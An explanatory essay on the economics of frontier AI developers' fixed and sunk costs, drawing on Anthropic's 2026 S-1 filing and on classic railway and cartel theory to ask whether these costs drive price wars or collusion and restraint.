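# Fixed costs and restraint in AI development: do they drive races or cartels?

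## Which of an AI developer's costs are fixed?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, Elon Musk's company), train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Each spends billions of dollars on chips, data centres and researchers before a new model brings in any revenue. It then sells use of the model by the token, a small fragment of text or code. Running the finished model to answer a customer, known as inference, costs little compared with this initial spending.

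Economists have long disagreed about what happens when a few rivals all have this cost structure. Some expect a price war. A firm that has already paid for its plant gains from any sale priced above the cost of producing one more unit, so each firm cuts its price to fill its capacity, the others follow, and all of them may sell below average cost for years, leaving little money for caution. Other economists expect cooperation, because rivals who can see a price war coming have an unusually strong reason to agree not to start one. High entry costs also mean that only a few firms need to agree.

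The disagreement matters for AI because some of the people who run these companies want the industry to slow down. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slower release of new capabilities, and that Anthropic had released a new model the week before. Such calls will have little effect if large fixed costs force developers to race. But if those costs push rivals towards agreement, a joint slowdown is conceivable, and so is price-fixing. Both predictions assume "high fixed costs", a term that covers several different kinds of cost.

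### Fixed, sunk, avoidable and marginal

A fixed cost does not change with the amount a firm sells in the period. A sunk cost is one the firm has paid or committed to pay and cannot recover by stopping. An avoidable cost goes away if the firm stops the activity. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit.

Suppose a baker sells 3,000 loaves a month. Each month she pays $3,000 in rent on a lease she can't end before December, $3,000 to an assistant who works month to month, and $1 a loaf for flour and electricity. Rent and wages are both fixed, since neither changes with the number of loaves, but only the rent is sunk, since she would owe it even if she closed. A loaf costs her $3 on average. She would save $2 a loaf by closing the shop, and $1 by baking one loaf fewer.

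A rival then opens across the street, and the price falls to $2.50. She loses money every month but should still stay open, because closing would leave her paying rent with no income. If the price falls below $2, she should close. Late in the afternoon, when the oven is already hot and the assistant is there anyway, she gains by selling an extra loaf for $1.10. When the lease ends in January, the rent becomes avoidable too, so she should close if the price is still $2.50.

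So a cost is sunk only up to some date, and an argument about fixed costs in AI has to give the date.

### What Anthropic spends

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 to add third-quarter results. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and has not published comparable tables. Most of what follows therefore describes one company in an unusual year.

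Compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them) is the largest cost. Josh You puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note for the research group Epoch AI. Business Standard reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, out of $12.65 billion of operating expenses. Josh You also finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic.

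The costs sort roughly as follows.

| Cost | Does it move with sales in the quarter? | Can the developer escape it by stopping? |
|---|---|---|
| A finished training run | No | No |
| The next training run, and experiments | No | Yes, except for chips already under contract |
| Staff | No | Yes, within months |
| Data centres and long-term compute contracts | No | Mostly not, for years |
| Compute rented at short notice | Partly | Yes, when the term ends |
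| Inference | Chip time does, the cash bill often does not | Only in part |
| Resellers' fees | Yes | Yes |

Training and experiments are fixed costs because neither depends on how many tokens the company later sells. The final training run produces the model that customers use, and experiments are the many other runs in which researchers find out what is worth putting into it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* has the most careful breakdown. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access to its model Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware calculated that remainder, and Anthropic has not published it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's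 on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for research compute over the same six months, but that exceeds the whole compute bill, so it is probably the total research and development expense, including wages.

Anthropic does not explain how it splits compute between training, research and serving, so it is unclear how much of the $5.93 billion went into final runs. The split matters because the company cannot undo its spending on a finished run, whereas researchers can still cancel an experiment planned for next month.

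**Staff.** Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If Kahn's $9.7 billion is total research expense, subtracting research compute leaves under $4 billion over six months for researchers' pay, share awards, data and everything else. This remainder is a rough ceiling on research staff costs. Wages are fixed within a quarter and avoidable within a few months, but a dismissed AI researcher is likely to join a competitor. Spending is also shifting from wages to compute. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and the cost of that work is part of compute spending.

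### How much of the compute is sunk?

Anthropic rents most of its hardware, and the rental contracts turn a fixed cost into a sunk one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that by the November amendment the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

This number is a sum over many years, with some payments due as late as 2045. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That alone is roughly what Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate of sales.

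Anthropic's long-term contracts seem to be mostly sunk costs. Tom's Hardware reviewed which ones the company could leave. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036 and Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 (since raised to about $121 billion), whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It cannot leave its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, at about $161.2 billion in rent, without defaulting. The main exception is the SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Reuters, working from an earlier draft with a total of $518 billion, reported that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, a figure relayed in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

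It may overstate things a little, because a firm that cannot cancel a contract can sometimes pass the capacity on to another firm and recover part of the cost. Under the SpaceXAI deal, for example, SpaceXAI, which trains the Grok models, will rent chips owned by SpaceX to Anthropic, a direct rival. While chips are scarce, a developer that wants fewer of them can presumably find a taker, if its contracts allow it. In a slump, with every developer trying to shed capacity at once, the resale price would be much lower just when a developer would most want to sell.

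Anthropic's revenue is much less firmly committed than its spending. Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its promised spending.

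### What one more token costs

Most of Anthropic's inference cost is fixed in the short term, even though every answer uses chip time. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year before. The remaining 15 cents is an average, and most of it covers capacity that Anthropic had to pay for anyway, because it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic says this compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand".

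The marginal cost of tokens depends on how busy the developer's chips are. If some sit idle under a multi-year contract, another million tokens costs almost nothing. If all are busy, the developer must take chips from research or rent more at short notice, and the extra tokens cost more than average.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, at prices well above those in its long contracts. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to around $1.70 (dividing Rijo's revenue figure by You's compute figure), and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations accounts for part of that swing. Nearly all of Anthropic's future compute is under contract for years, as the $895 billion suggests, but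 about half of its compute spending that summer went to capacity it could drop fairly soon.

The cut that cloud platforms keep when they resell Claude tracks sales more closely than computing costs do, because Anthropic pays it on every such sale, however many chips are idle. It is part of partner fees and marketing, which together cost another 19 cents per dollar of first-half revenue, more than serving did.

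An 85% margin would have surprised most people two years earlier. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of the market for foundation models (large models trained on broad data that others adapt to particular tasks), cited many observers who thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra thought this looked close to Bertrand competition, in which rivals with near-identical products bid the price down to marginal cost. They also cautioned that it is hard to tell whether a firm sells below cost in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand, which is still true. Anthropic's margin does not prove them wrong about 2024, when its own accounts may well have looked different. Prices are also still under pressure. Lower prices and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second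 and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Their account of the cost structure has held up better than their observation about prices. They find large economies of scale, because training costs the same for one customer or a million, so the cost per unit falls as a firm sells more. They also find economies of scope, because one model can write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, so a firm can serve many markets without paying to train a model for each. Both favour a small number of large firms. Yet they saw fierce competition at the time of writing. Enormous costs had not kept out xAI, which was willing to pay them and, they noted, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

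### Why a model is not a railway

A railway company that stops building still owns track that can carry trains for decades but has no other use. An AI developer's assets do not last as long, and they can be put to other uses.

A model loses its value quickly. When Korinek and Vipra ranked the four leading labs in November 2024, each had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. GPT-4 was the clear leader in September 2023, but a little over a year later 16 labs had a model better than its original version. By then OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. The pattern held in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi partly attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to a run of models that people disliked while OpenAI's newest one impressed them. He thinks Anthropic regained the lead with its next release,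 Opus 5.5, but he vouches for that lead only until OpenAI's next models appear. His ranking is one well-informed user's opinion, but it suggests that a model loses its value much faster than a railway does.

Developers therefore pay the "fixed" cost of a model again with each new model, and at Anthropic's rate of growth that cost is larger each time. This gives them a reason to keep training, because a developer that stops is left with an aging product that close rivals will soon match at a lower price. But it also lets them reconsider every few months. The cost of the last model is sunk and the cost of the next is not, so a company that wants to slow down can start its next training run later without abandoning a half-built project.

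An AI developer cannot easily stop paying for its chips. Compute contracts are the long-lived sunk cost in AI, and they outlast any model trained under them by years.

Chips are also easier to reuse than railway track, which can only carry trains between the towns it connects. A chip that trained a model in the morning can often serve customers in the afternoon. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reports. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company uses chips of four makes from several clouds, and that it told investors the software that assigns jobs to them took years of heavy investment. Presumably some chips still suit one kind of job better than another.

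But as long as the sharing works, a developer can offer customers the compute it withdraws from research. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. When that is so, research uses chips that could be earning revenue, and a pause would recover some of that revenue. If demand were slack, the freed chips would have no customers waiting and the rent would still be due. How much committed compute adds to the cost of a pause therefore depends on customer demand at the time.

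### What a developer can hold back

Most cartel economics is about price and output, while most calls for restraint in AI are about safety and the speed of research. People conflate the two when they say that competition makes restraint impossible, or that agreement among a few firms would make it easy. A developer can hold back four different things, and each affects different costs.

A developer can hold back from price competition by not undercutting its rivals. It doesn't have to change what it builds to do this. It earns more revenue from each token and still pays for the same chips.

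An AI developer can hold back output by selling fewer tokens than it could, or hold back capacity by signing for fewer data centres. Selling fewer tokens saves very little once the data centre contracts exist. Signing for fewer data centres saves a great deal, but the developer has to decide a year or more before the capacity would have arrived, and the effect on rivals is delayed just as long.

An AI developer is "pacing" when it deliberately develops capability more slowly than it could, and "racing" when it develops capability as fast as it can. Pacing mainly affects experiments and the next training run, the part of the research budget that the developer can still avoid spending. A developer that is pacing may keep cutting prices and adding data centres.

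Safety spending differs from the other three because the public wants more of it, and the fear is that developers will hold back. It covers the money, staff, compute and time that go into finding and reducing the harms a model may cause. It is also the hardest of the four to observe from outside. The three main costs that Tom's Hardware reports from Anthropic's accounts are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety work presumably falls under research and development, where it uses the same chips and many of the same people as capability work. A developer can easily look up a rival's price, but it has no comparable way to learn whether the rival has taken a tenth of its safety researchers off their projects.

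Restraint in research can also increase output. Suppose every developer agreed to halve its research compute and kept the agreement while customers were still queuing for capacity. Developers would use the freed chips to serve those customers. Capability would advance more slowly, output would jump, and prices would probably fall, so the agreement would look like a price war to anyone who watched only the price of tokens.

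## Why would high fixed costs make rivals cut prices and expand?

A firm with large sunk costs gains by filling its spare capacity, even at a price too low to have justified building it. A small example shows how far this can push prices down.

### Two developers, one market

Suppose two AI developers each have sunk fixed costs of $10 billion a year. Supplying one more unit of output (say, a large bundle of tokens) costs either developer $1. Customers buy 4 billion units a year from whichever developer is cheaper, and each developer has enough chips to serve them all. If the two split the market equally, each sells 2 billion units at an average cost of $6 ($5 fixed plus $1 marginal), so both break even at a price of $6.

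Then one of them charges $5.50. It sells all 4 billion units at $4.50 above marginal cost and has $8 billion left after fixed costs. Its rival sells nothing and loses $10 billion. The rival can shrink that loss to $1 billion by matching the price, or make nearly $8 billion by charging $5.49. Whatever it does, one of the two soon has a reason to cut its price further.

| Price | Profit of each developer if they split the market | Profit of a developer that has the whole market |
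|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $0 | $10 billion |
| $5.50 | –$1 billion | $8 billion |
| $3.50 | –$5 billion | $0 |
| $2.00 | –$8 billion | –$6 billion |
| $1.00 | –$10 billion | –$10 billion |

Below $3.50, a developer loses money even if it has every customer, but it would lose more with only half of them. Developers therefore gain by undercutting each other until the price reaches $1, where a sale brings in no more than it costs. Korinek and Vipra thought they saw this kind of price competition, called Bertrand competition, among AI labs in 2024.

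How long the price war lasts depends on how much of the $10 billion is sunk. If each developer could avoid half of its fixed costs by shutting down, it would still lose $5 billion by closing, and with half the market it would do better to close once the price fell below $3.50. Long compute contracts make more of the fixed costs unavoidable, so prices fall further and the price war lasts longer.

With the same numbers, each firm also has a reason to expand, because average cost is $6 for a developer that sells 2 billion units and $3.50 for one that sells 4 billion. If both add capacity for this reason, each has more capacity to fill.

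### The doctrine of ruinous competition

American economists developed this argument for the railways, and Arthur Twining Hadley gave its classic statement in *Railroad Transportation* (1885). In David Ricardo's account of competition, producers stop producing when the price falls below their cost, so supply shrinks and the price recovers. Hadley thought the first step failed because "it very often involves worse loss to stop producing than to produce below cost."

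Hadley thought Ricardo's account still worked for grocers. If one grocer sells below cost, a competing grocer can stop selling for a while. Most of the second grocer's expenses stop too, while the first loses more money with every sale. But a railway that stops carrying freight still has to pay interest on its construction debt and repair weather damage to its track.

Hadley's example is a railroad line that carries 100,000 tons a month at 25 cents a ton. Ten cents pays for running the trains, five for repairs and general expenses, and ten for interest. A parallel line opens, and the two cut their rates to 20 cents, then 15, then 11. At 11 cents the old line loses 14 cents on every ton it carries. It keeps running because it would lose 15 cents a ton if it turned the freight away, since it would still have to pay for repairs, general expenses and interest.

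Bankruptcy doesn't end a railway price war, because the track can still be used. Hadley thought a bankrupt railway competed more recklessly because it had stopped paying interest. Similarly, if an AI developer failed, whoever bought its data centres' chips cheaply could presumably sell tokens for less than the developer could have afforded to charge.

Hadley also showed how overexpansion starts. Pig iron sold for about $33 a ton in 1870, roughly what it cost to make. By September 1872 the price had reached nearly $54, and American producers raised their yearly output from 1.9 million tons to about 2.9 million. The price fell to $24 by the end of 1874 and averaged less than $18 in 1878. Letting a furnace go out could ruin the business, so owners sold millions of tons below cost for six years. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie wrote in *The Bugaboo of Trusts* that a manufacturer with millions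 of dollars invested loses less by running at a loss on each ton than by cutting production.

Hovenkamp (2009) writes in *United States Competition Policy in Crisis* that by about 1900 many economists had extended the argument from railways to ordinary manufacturing. Hadley opposed the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, because he thought industries with high fixed costs needed monopoly or collusion to avoid ruin.

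Evidence of ruinous competition was weaker in manufacturing. Eliot Jones (1920), in *Is Competition in Industry Ruinous*, compared the fixed costs of railways with those of industrial firms and then examined 15 industries, from iron and steel to bicycles and asphalt. J. M. Clark (1923), in *Studies in the Economics of Overhead Costs*, reports Jones's finding that large businesses with heavy fixed capital did not show the effects of ruinous competition. Clark thought the nearest thing to it was probably in small shops and on farms.

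Jones's result doesn't prove that competition among such firms is harmless. Trusts had formed in several of his industries, including sugar, tobacco and whisky, so healthy profits there may only mean that the firms had stopped competing. Clark seems to have recognized this. He concluded that business had developed checks strong enough to protect its earnings, "whatever might be the natural effects of unchecked competition".

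### Why would anyone build?

The main reply to Hadley is that investors can foresee a price war too. If both developers in the example expected a price of $1, neither would commit $10 billion, because each would expect to lose it. Justice Joseph Story used this reasoning in 1837, in his dissent in a US Supreme Court case about a toll bridge in Boston. Hovenkamp recounts that Story argued no reasonable investor would have built the bridge without a guarantee against competitors.

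Clark applied the point to new entrants. Someone planning a large new plant can be sure that existing firms will respond and that the market will be different once the plant opens. Such an investor wants the prospect of a substantial profit margin before investing in something "from which there is no easy retreat".

If every investor were this careful, industries with high fixed costs would have few firms and profitable prices. Clark gives several reasons why these industries build too much capacity anyway. Firms build enough to meet demand at the peak of a boom, and the plants remain after demand falls. Newcomers build because they want a place in the industry, whether or not it has unmet demand. A more efficient plant can be worth building even when the industry already has too many. The old plants remain available and reopen whenever prices rise.

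All of this could happen in AI. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives in June 2026, Chris Bryant notes that labs must commit to compute well before they need it, which Amodei has called a "hellish demand prediction problem". Newer chips do more work for the same money, and developers may also build to have the leading model, whatever they expect to earn on tokens.

Foresight makes permanent ruin unlikely, but companies can still lose money for years after a boom in which everyone built too much. The losses last about as long as the surplus. Chips age much faster than railway track, so a glut of AI compute should clear sooner, if developers can stop adding to it. Contracts that run into the 2030s may prevent them from stopping.

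### What keeps price above marginal cost

Undercutting looked so profitable in the example partly because each developer could immediately serve the whole market. If each instead has chips for only 2 billion units, a developer that cuts its price from $6 to $5.50 sells the same 2 billion units as before and earns $1 billion less. Clark had also noticed that the motive for cutthroat pricing disappears at full capacity, because an extra unit then costs more than the average one.

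In the 1830s, Augustin Cournot modeled firms that choose how much to produce and found that a few firms would keep the price well above the competitive level. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that if firms choose prices instead, two are enough to bring it down to that level. In 1983, David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed how both could be right. In their model, two firms first choose how much capacity to build and then set prices. Each knows that spare capacity will lead to price cuts, so each builds less, and the price ends up at the level Cournot predicted.

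A firm would hold back if expanding lowered the price so much that it earned less overall. Suppose the price has to fall by $2.50 to sell each extra billion units. With capacity for 2 billion units each, the developers sell at $6, and each earns $10 billion above marginal cost, just enough to cover its fixed costs. If one of them builds capacity for 3 billion and uses all of it, the price drops to $3.50 and that developer earns only $7.5 billion above marginal cost.

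The result assumes that firms know what demand will be, but builders of surplus plants misjudge it. It also depends on which customers a sold-out firm turns away, and it requires capacity to be harder to change than price. AI only partly meets this last condition. A developer can rent chips at short notice, or move them from research to serving customers, much faster than a steelmaker can build a furnace, so a developer that looks full may have a good deal of capacity in reserve.

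Product differences also soften price competition. Hovenkamp points out that the ruinous competition argument assumed identical goods, and that economists largely dropped it in the 1930s once they had models of goods that differ. When products differ, a small price cut wins over only some of the rival's customers. In the example, if the rival keeps its price at $6, a cut to $5.50 raises the developer's profit only if it attracts more than about 11% of the rival's customers, because the developer also earns less on its existing sales.

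The prospect of customers resisting a later increase can also make a firm hesitate to cut its price. Clark mentions a company that cut its price to 58 cents in a dull period and tried to charge 65 cents when demand revived. Its customers objected that manufacturing costs had not changed and that they had set their own prices assuming 58 cents would last.

Switching costs can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to cut prices. A customer who would have to rewrite software or retrain staff will not change supplier to save a few cents, so a price cut wins little business from rivals. But customers who will find it hard to leave later are worth more to win now, so firms may charge very little while the market is growing and many buyers have not yet chosen a supplier, then raise prices afterwards.

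### When the market grows, so can the bill

A developer decides how much to spend on its next model, although so far the $10 billion of fixed cost has been a given, like the cost of laying a track. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) builds a theory on this difference. Some sunk costs are the price of entry, such as the cost of the smallest efficient plant. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend. Firms spend more on research or advertising because a better or better-known product wins more customers, so a larger market justifies more spending.

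Suppose AI customers together pay $20 billion a year above marginal cost, enough to cover two developers with fixed costs of $10 billion each. If the market doubles to $40 billion and $10 billion is still enough to compete, the market can support four developers. But if customers switch to whichever model is better, one of the original two can spend $20 billion to pull ahead, and the other has to match it or lose its customers. The larger market can then still support only two developers, and a newcomer needs $20 billion to compete.

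Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but a few firms could dominate even a very large market in industries that advertised heavily.

Frontier AI seems to fit the second pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI have been multiplying their compute budgets, yet the companies near the front are mostly the same ones as in 2024. Entry is much easier further back, as the many labs that overtook the original GPT-4 showed. A growing market has paid for larger budgets at the frontier and more competitors behind it.

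Price wars usually end because demand grows. But if developers respond to that growth by raising their fixed costs, they can double their sales and still be no closer to covering those costs.

### Is inference a commodity?

Spending on quality is profitable only if customers will pay enough for it. Narayanan and Kapur argue in their 2026 essay *Up the Stack* that in the long run customers won't. They expect competition to push the price of running a model towards the marginal cost of a token, and they think inference fits the conditions for ruinous competition even better than earlier infrastructure industries did.

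They give five reasons. At least three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have stayed at the frontier with models that perform similarly, and public benchmarks let customers see this. Those companies also have similar costs, since research ideas spread quickly. A developer can sell tokens almost anywhere, whereas a railway had no competitor on some stretches of its line. Prices can change at any moment, and cheaper models from behind the frontier hold them down. Finally, many customers can switch models easily because routing software can send the same request to any provider.

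Older evidence supports the claim that the leading models are similar. Korinek and Vipra used a popular ranking from November 2024 to calculate that users would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58% of the time. Meta was by then giving away its Llama models, which Korinek and Vipra describe as competition pushing the price to zero.

Narayanan and Kapur do not think developers can make up for thin margins with volume. They start from estimates that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. The industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover that investment over five years at a net margin of 5%. The higher figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

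They expect the squeeze to come later, though, once what they call the upgrade treadmill slows. For now, expensive training runs still produce better models, so developers keep training new ones. A developer that sold tokens at marginal cost during this stage would have nothing left to pay for its next model, and would have to find outside money or stop training.

They acknowledge that two of their assumptions are open to dispute. They think compute is only temporarily scarce, but the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the scarcity to keep developers' margins high. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the thin profits of railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those industries are a poor guide to AI.

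They also expect developers to escape price competition by selling products that are harder to replace than a model. Customers have a reason to stay with a coding tool such as Claude Code, or with an assistant that has accumulated their company's documents, history and working habits. If this works, tokens could become a commodity while the companies that sell them remain very profitable.

### The price cuts of 2026

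Prices fell sharply in 2026. In June, Bryant reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was considering "drastic" price cuts to reduce Anthropic's lead among business customers. By August, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), OpenAI was cutting the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, then its most capable model. This lowered what many customers paid, although the price of Fable 5 didn't change.

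List prices can mislead, because customers get discounts and move between models. The best evidence on what businesses actually pay comes from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that American businesses on Ramp paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in early September, down from $1.15 in March. Between the start of August and early September, OpenAI's average fell by 38% to 48 cents, and Anthropic's by 22% to 90 cents.

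Part of this was customers switching to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. If usage means tokens, that shift could have lowered the average price by at most 15%, even if the other models had been free. The rest must have come from price cuts or from customers switching models within each group, such as from Fable 5 to Opus 5.

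Anthropic's accounts suggest that moves between models mattered a lot. In the third quarter, lower prices and discounts cost it revenue equal to only about 3% of its sales. The two figures cover different customers and periods, but 3% is far below 22%. OpenAI has published nothing that allows the same comparison.

Prices may instead have fallen because costs fell. Narayanan and Kapur attribute falling token prices to efficiency improvements, and do not think they necessarily hurt developers, since cheaper tokens may increase demand enough to compensate. Profit margins help distinguish the two explanations, because they shrink if developers are undercutting one another but hold up if developers are only passing on savings.

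Anthropic's margin after serving costs rose steeply in the year to mid-2026. Its serving costs had clearly fallen much faster than its prices, so falling prices over that year were not a sign of ruinous competition. The summer's price cuts look more like competition for customers. OpenAI's costs are unlikely to have fallen by 38% in little more than a month, and Altman was reportedly thinking about a rival's customers when he considered the cuts. Cheaper inference probably made the cuts affordable, and competition probably determined their timing.

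Throughout the year, businesses on Ramp also paid Anthropic nearly twice as much per token as they paid OpenAI. Unless Anthropic's customers were choosing more expensive models, this gap means that tokens are not a pure commodity. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, thinks Anthropic probably has some pricing power but is losing it as OpenAI wins a growing share of tokens by charging less. Chinese developers may have added to the pressure to cut prices without selling much. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used Chinese or open-source models, but the others could threaten to switch to them.

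The railways Hadley described cut their rates to fill empty space on their trains. Anthropic had no such reason, since it was short of chips that summer. It may have cut prices to keep customers who would be expensive to win back. A price war like the railways' would require idle capacity. AI developers have ordered a great deal of capacity that has yet to arrive, and if demand falls short when it does, some of it will be idle.

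## Why would high fixed costs make rivals collude or stay out?

Two developers who expect a price war would both do better to avoid it. In the earlier example, each developer had sunk costs of $10 billion a year and lost that full amount once the price fell to $1. Suppose they both charge $8 instead, and customers still buy 4 billion units. Each then sells 2 billion units at $7 above marginal cost and makes a profit of $4 billion. Fixed costs make a price war more dangerous, because a firm with none would earn nothing, whereas these two could go bankrupt. John Murray Forbes, a 19th-century railway president, said, "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition" (quoted in Ulen 1979, *A Critique of Cartel Theory*).

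But when both developers charge $8, either of them could charge $7.99, sell all 4 billion units and make almost $18 billion that year. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, so each developer keeps its price up only while that pays better than cheating. Fixed costs give firms a motive to collude, but it's less obvious whether they also make firms better able to do so.

### When does cheating pay?

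*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard calculation for tacit collusion, in which rivals hold back for fear of retaliation, without an agreement. The same arithmetic applies to a secret cartel.

Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit of Π a year, before fixed costs. Each firm gets Π/n every year as long as they all keep to the high price. If one firm slightly undercuts the others, it gets all of Π for one year and nothing after that, because everyone then charges marginal cost for good.

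The choice depends on the firm's discount factor, δ, which is the value it puts today on a dollar it will receive next year. At an interest rate of 10%, δ is 1/1.10, or about 0.91. A dollar every year, starting now, is worth 1/(1 – δ) dollars today. So keeping to the high price is at least as good as cheating when

(Π/n) / (1 – δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 – 1/n.

Economists call 1 – 1/n the critical discount factor, where n is the number of firms. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. So two firms can collude if the interest rate is below 100%, three if it is below 50%, and five if it is below 25%.

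A sunk fixed cost does not affect this condition. The firm pays it every year, whether it colludes, cheats or fights a price war, so it reduces both sides by the same amount and cancels out. In the example, a developer that cheats gains $14 billion this year and loses $14 billion in every later year, whether its data centers cost $3 billion or $30 billion a year.

The condition is easy to meet if rivals respond within a year, because almost any solvent company borrows at less than 50%. But if a cheater can keep its advantage for five years, two firms can collude only at interest rates below about 15%, and three only below about 8%. Price cuts for AI models are usually visible within days, while a secret research project could stay hidden for much longer.

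### What changes if the fixed cost is avoidable?

Cheating brings a one-time gain and a loss in every later year. The critical discount factor is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the yearly loss. This version of the rule also covers firms that can avoid their fixed costs by shutting down.

Suppose F is avoidable, and the punishment for cheating leaves each firm with a profit of zero. The gain from cheating is still Π – Π/n. The yearly loss is now only Π/n – F, because a firm that gives up its share of the monopoly profit no longer has to pay F. The critical discount factor becomes

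(Π – Π/n) / (Π – F).

If two firms split a monopoly profit of 100 and each can avoid a fixed cost of 20 by leaving the market, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 50/80, or 0.625. Collusion then fails at interest rates above 60% instead of 100%, because a firm that can leave a price war has less to fear from starting one.

Zero profit is a reasonable guess at how bad the punishment could be. Lambson (1987), in *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found that credible punishments can push firms down to their "security levels", the least each can guarantee itself whatever its rivals do. A firm can guarantee itself zero if it can escape the fixed cost F by closing, but if F is sunk, its rivals can punish it more harshly. By this measure, an AI developer with ten-year compute contracts is a slightly more reliable cartel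 partner than one that rents its chips by the month.

High fixed costs have a small effect on collusion, which depends on how much of the cost is sunk. If a cost is entirely sunk, its size does not directly affect whether firms can collude, but it does so indirectly by influencing the number of firms and the capacity they build.

### Fewer rivals

A firm that hasn't yet entered the market can still avoid the fixed cost, so it enters only if it expects its profits to cover that cost. If the monopoly profit is 100 a year and entry costs the equivalent of 20 a year, up to five firms can share the profit and cover their costs. If entry costs 40, only two can. The cost is sunk once they enter, so the critical discount factor then depends only on the number of firms, and is 0.8 with five firms and 0.5 with two.

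High entry costs also protect firms that are already colluding. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that face a newcomer in some years, and assume that the newcomer drives the price down to marginal cost for that year. If this happens half the time, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the same as in a market with three permanent firms. The two firms have less to lose by cheating when a newcomer may soon wipe out their profits anyway.

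This protection works only against newcomers who can't or won't pay, and xAI paid.

### Spare capacity makes the threat credible

Unlike in the cases so far, a firm usually can't serve the whole market alone. An extra competitor may then even help a cartel. Brock and Scheinkman (1985) explain in *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* that an additional firm reduces the others' shares of the collusive profit, but also makes the collapse of the cartel more costly for all of them.

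Suppose customers would take 100 units if they were free, and one unit fewer for every dollar added to the price. Production costs nothing once a firm has built its capacity. A monopolist would sell 50 units at $50 each and make $2,500. Each firm has capacity for 20 units, so a firm that cheats on a cartel price of $50 can sell 20 units at just under $50 and make about $1,000.

| Number of firms | Yearly profit of each firm if all collude | Profit from cheating for a year | Yearly profit after collusion collapses | Critical discount factor |
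|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $833 | $1,000 | $800 | 0.83 |
| 4 | $625 | $1,000 | $400 | 0.63 |
| 5 | $500 | $1,000 | $100 | 0.56 |
| 6 | $417 | $1,000 | $0 | 0.58 |
| 10 | $250 | $1,000 | $0 | 0.75 |

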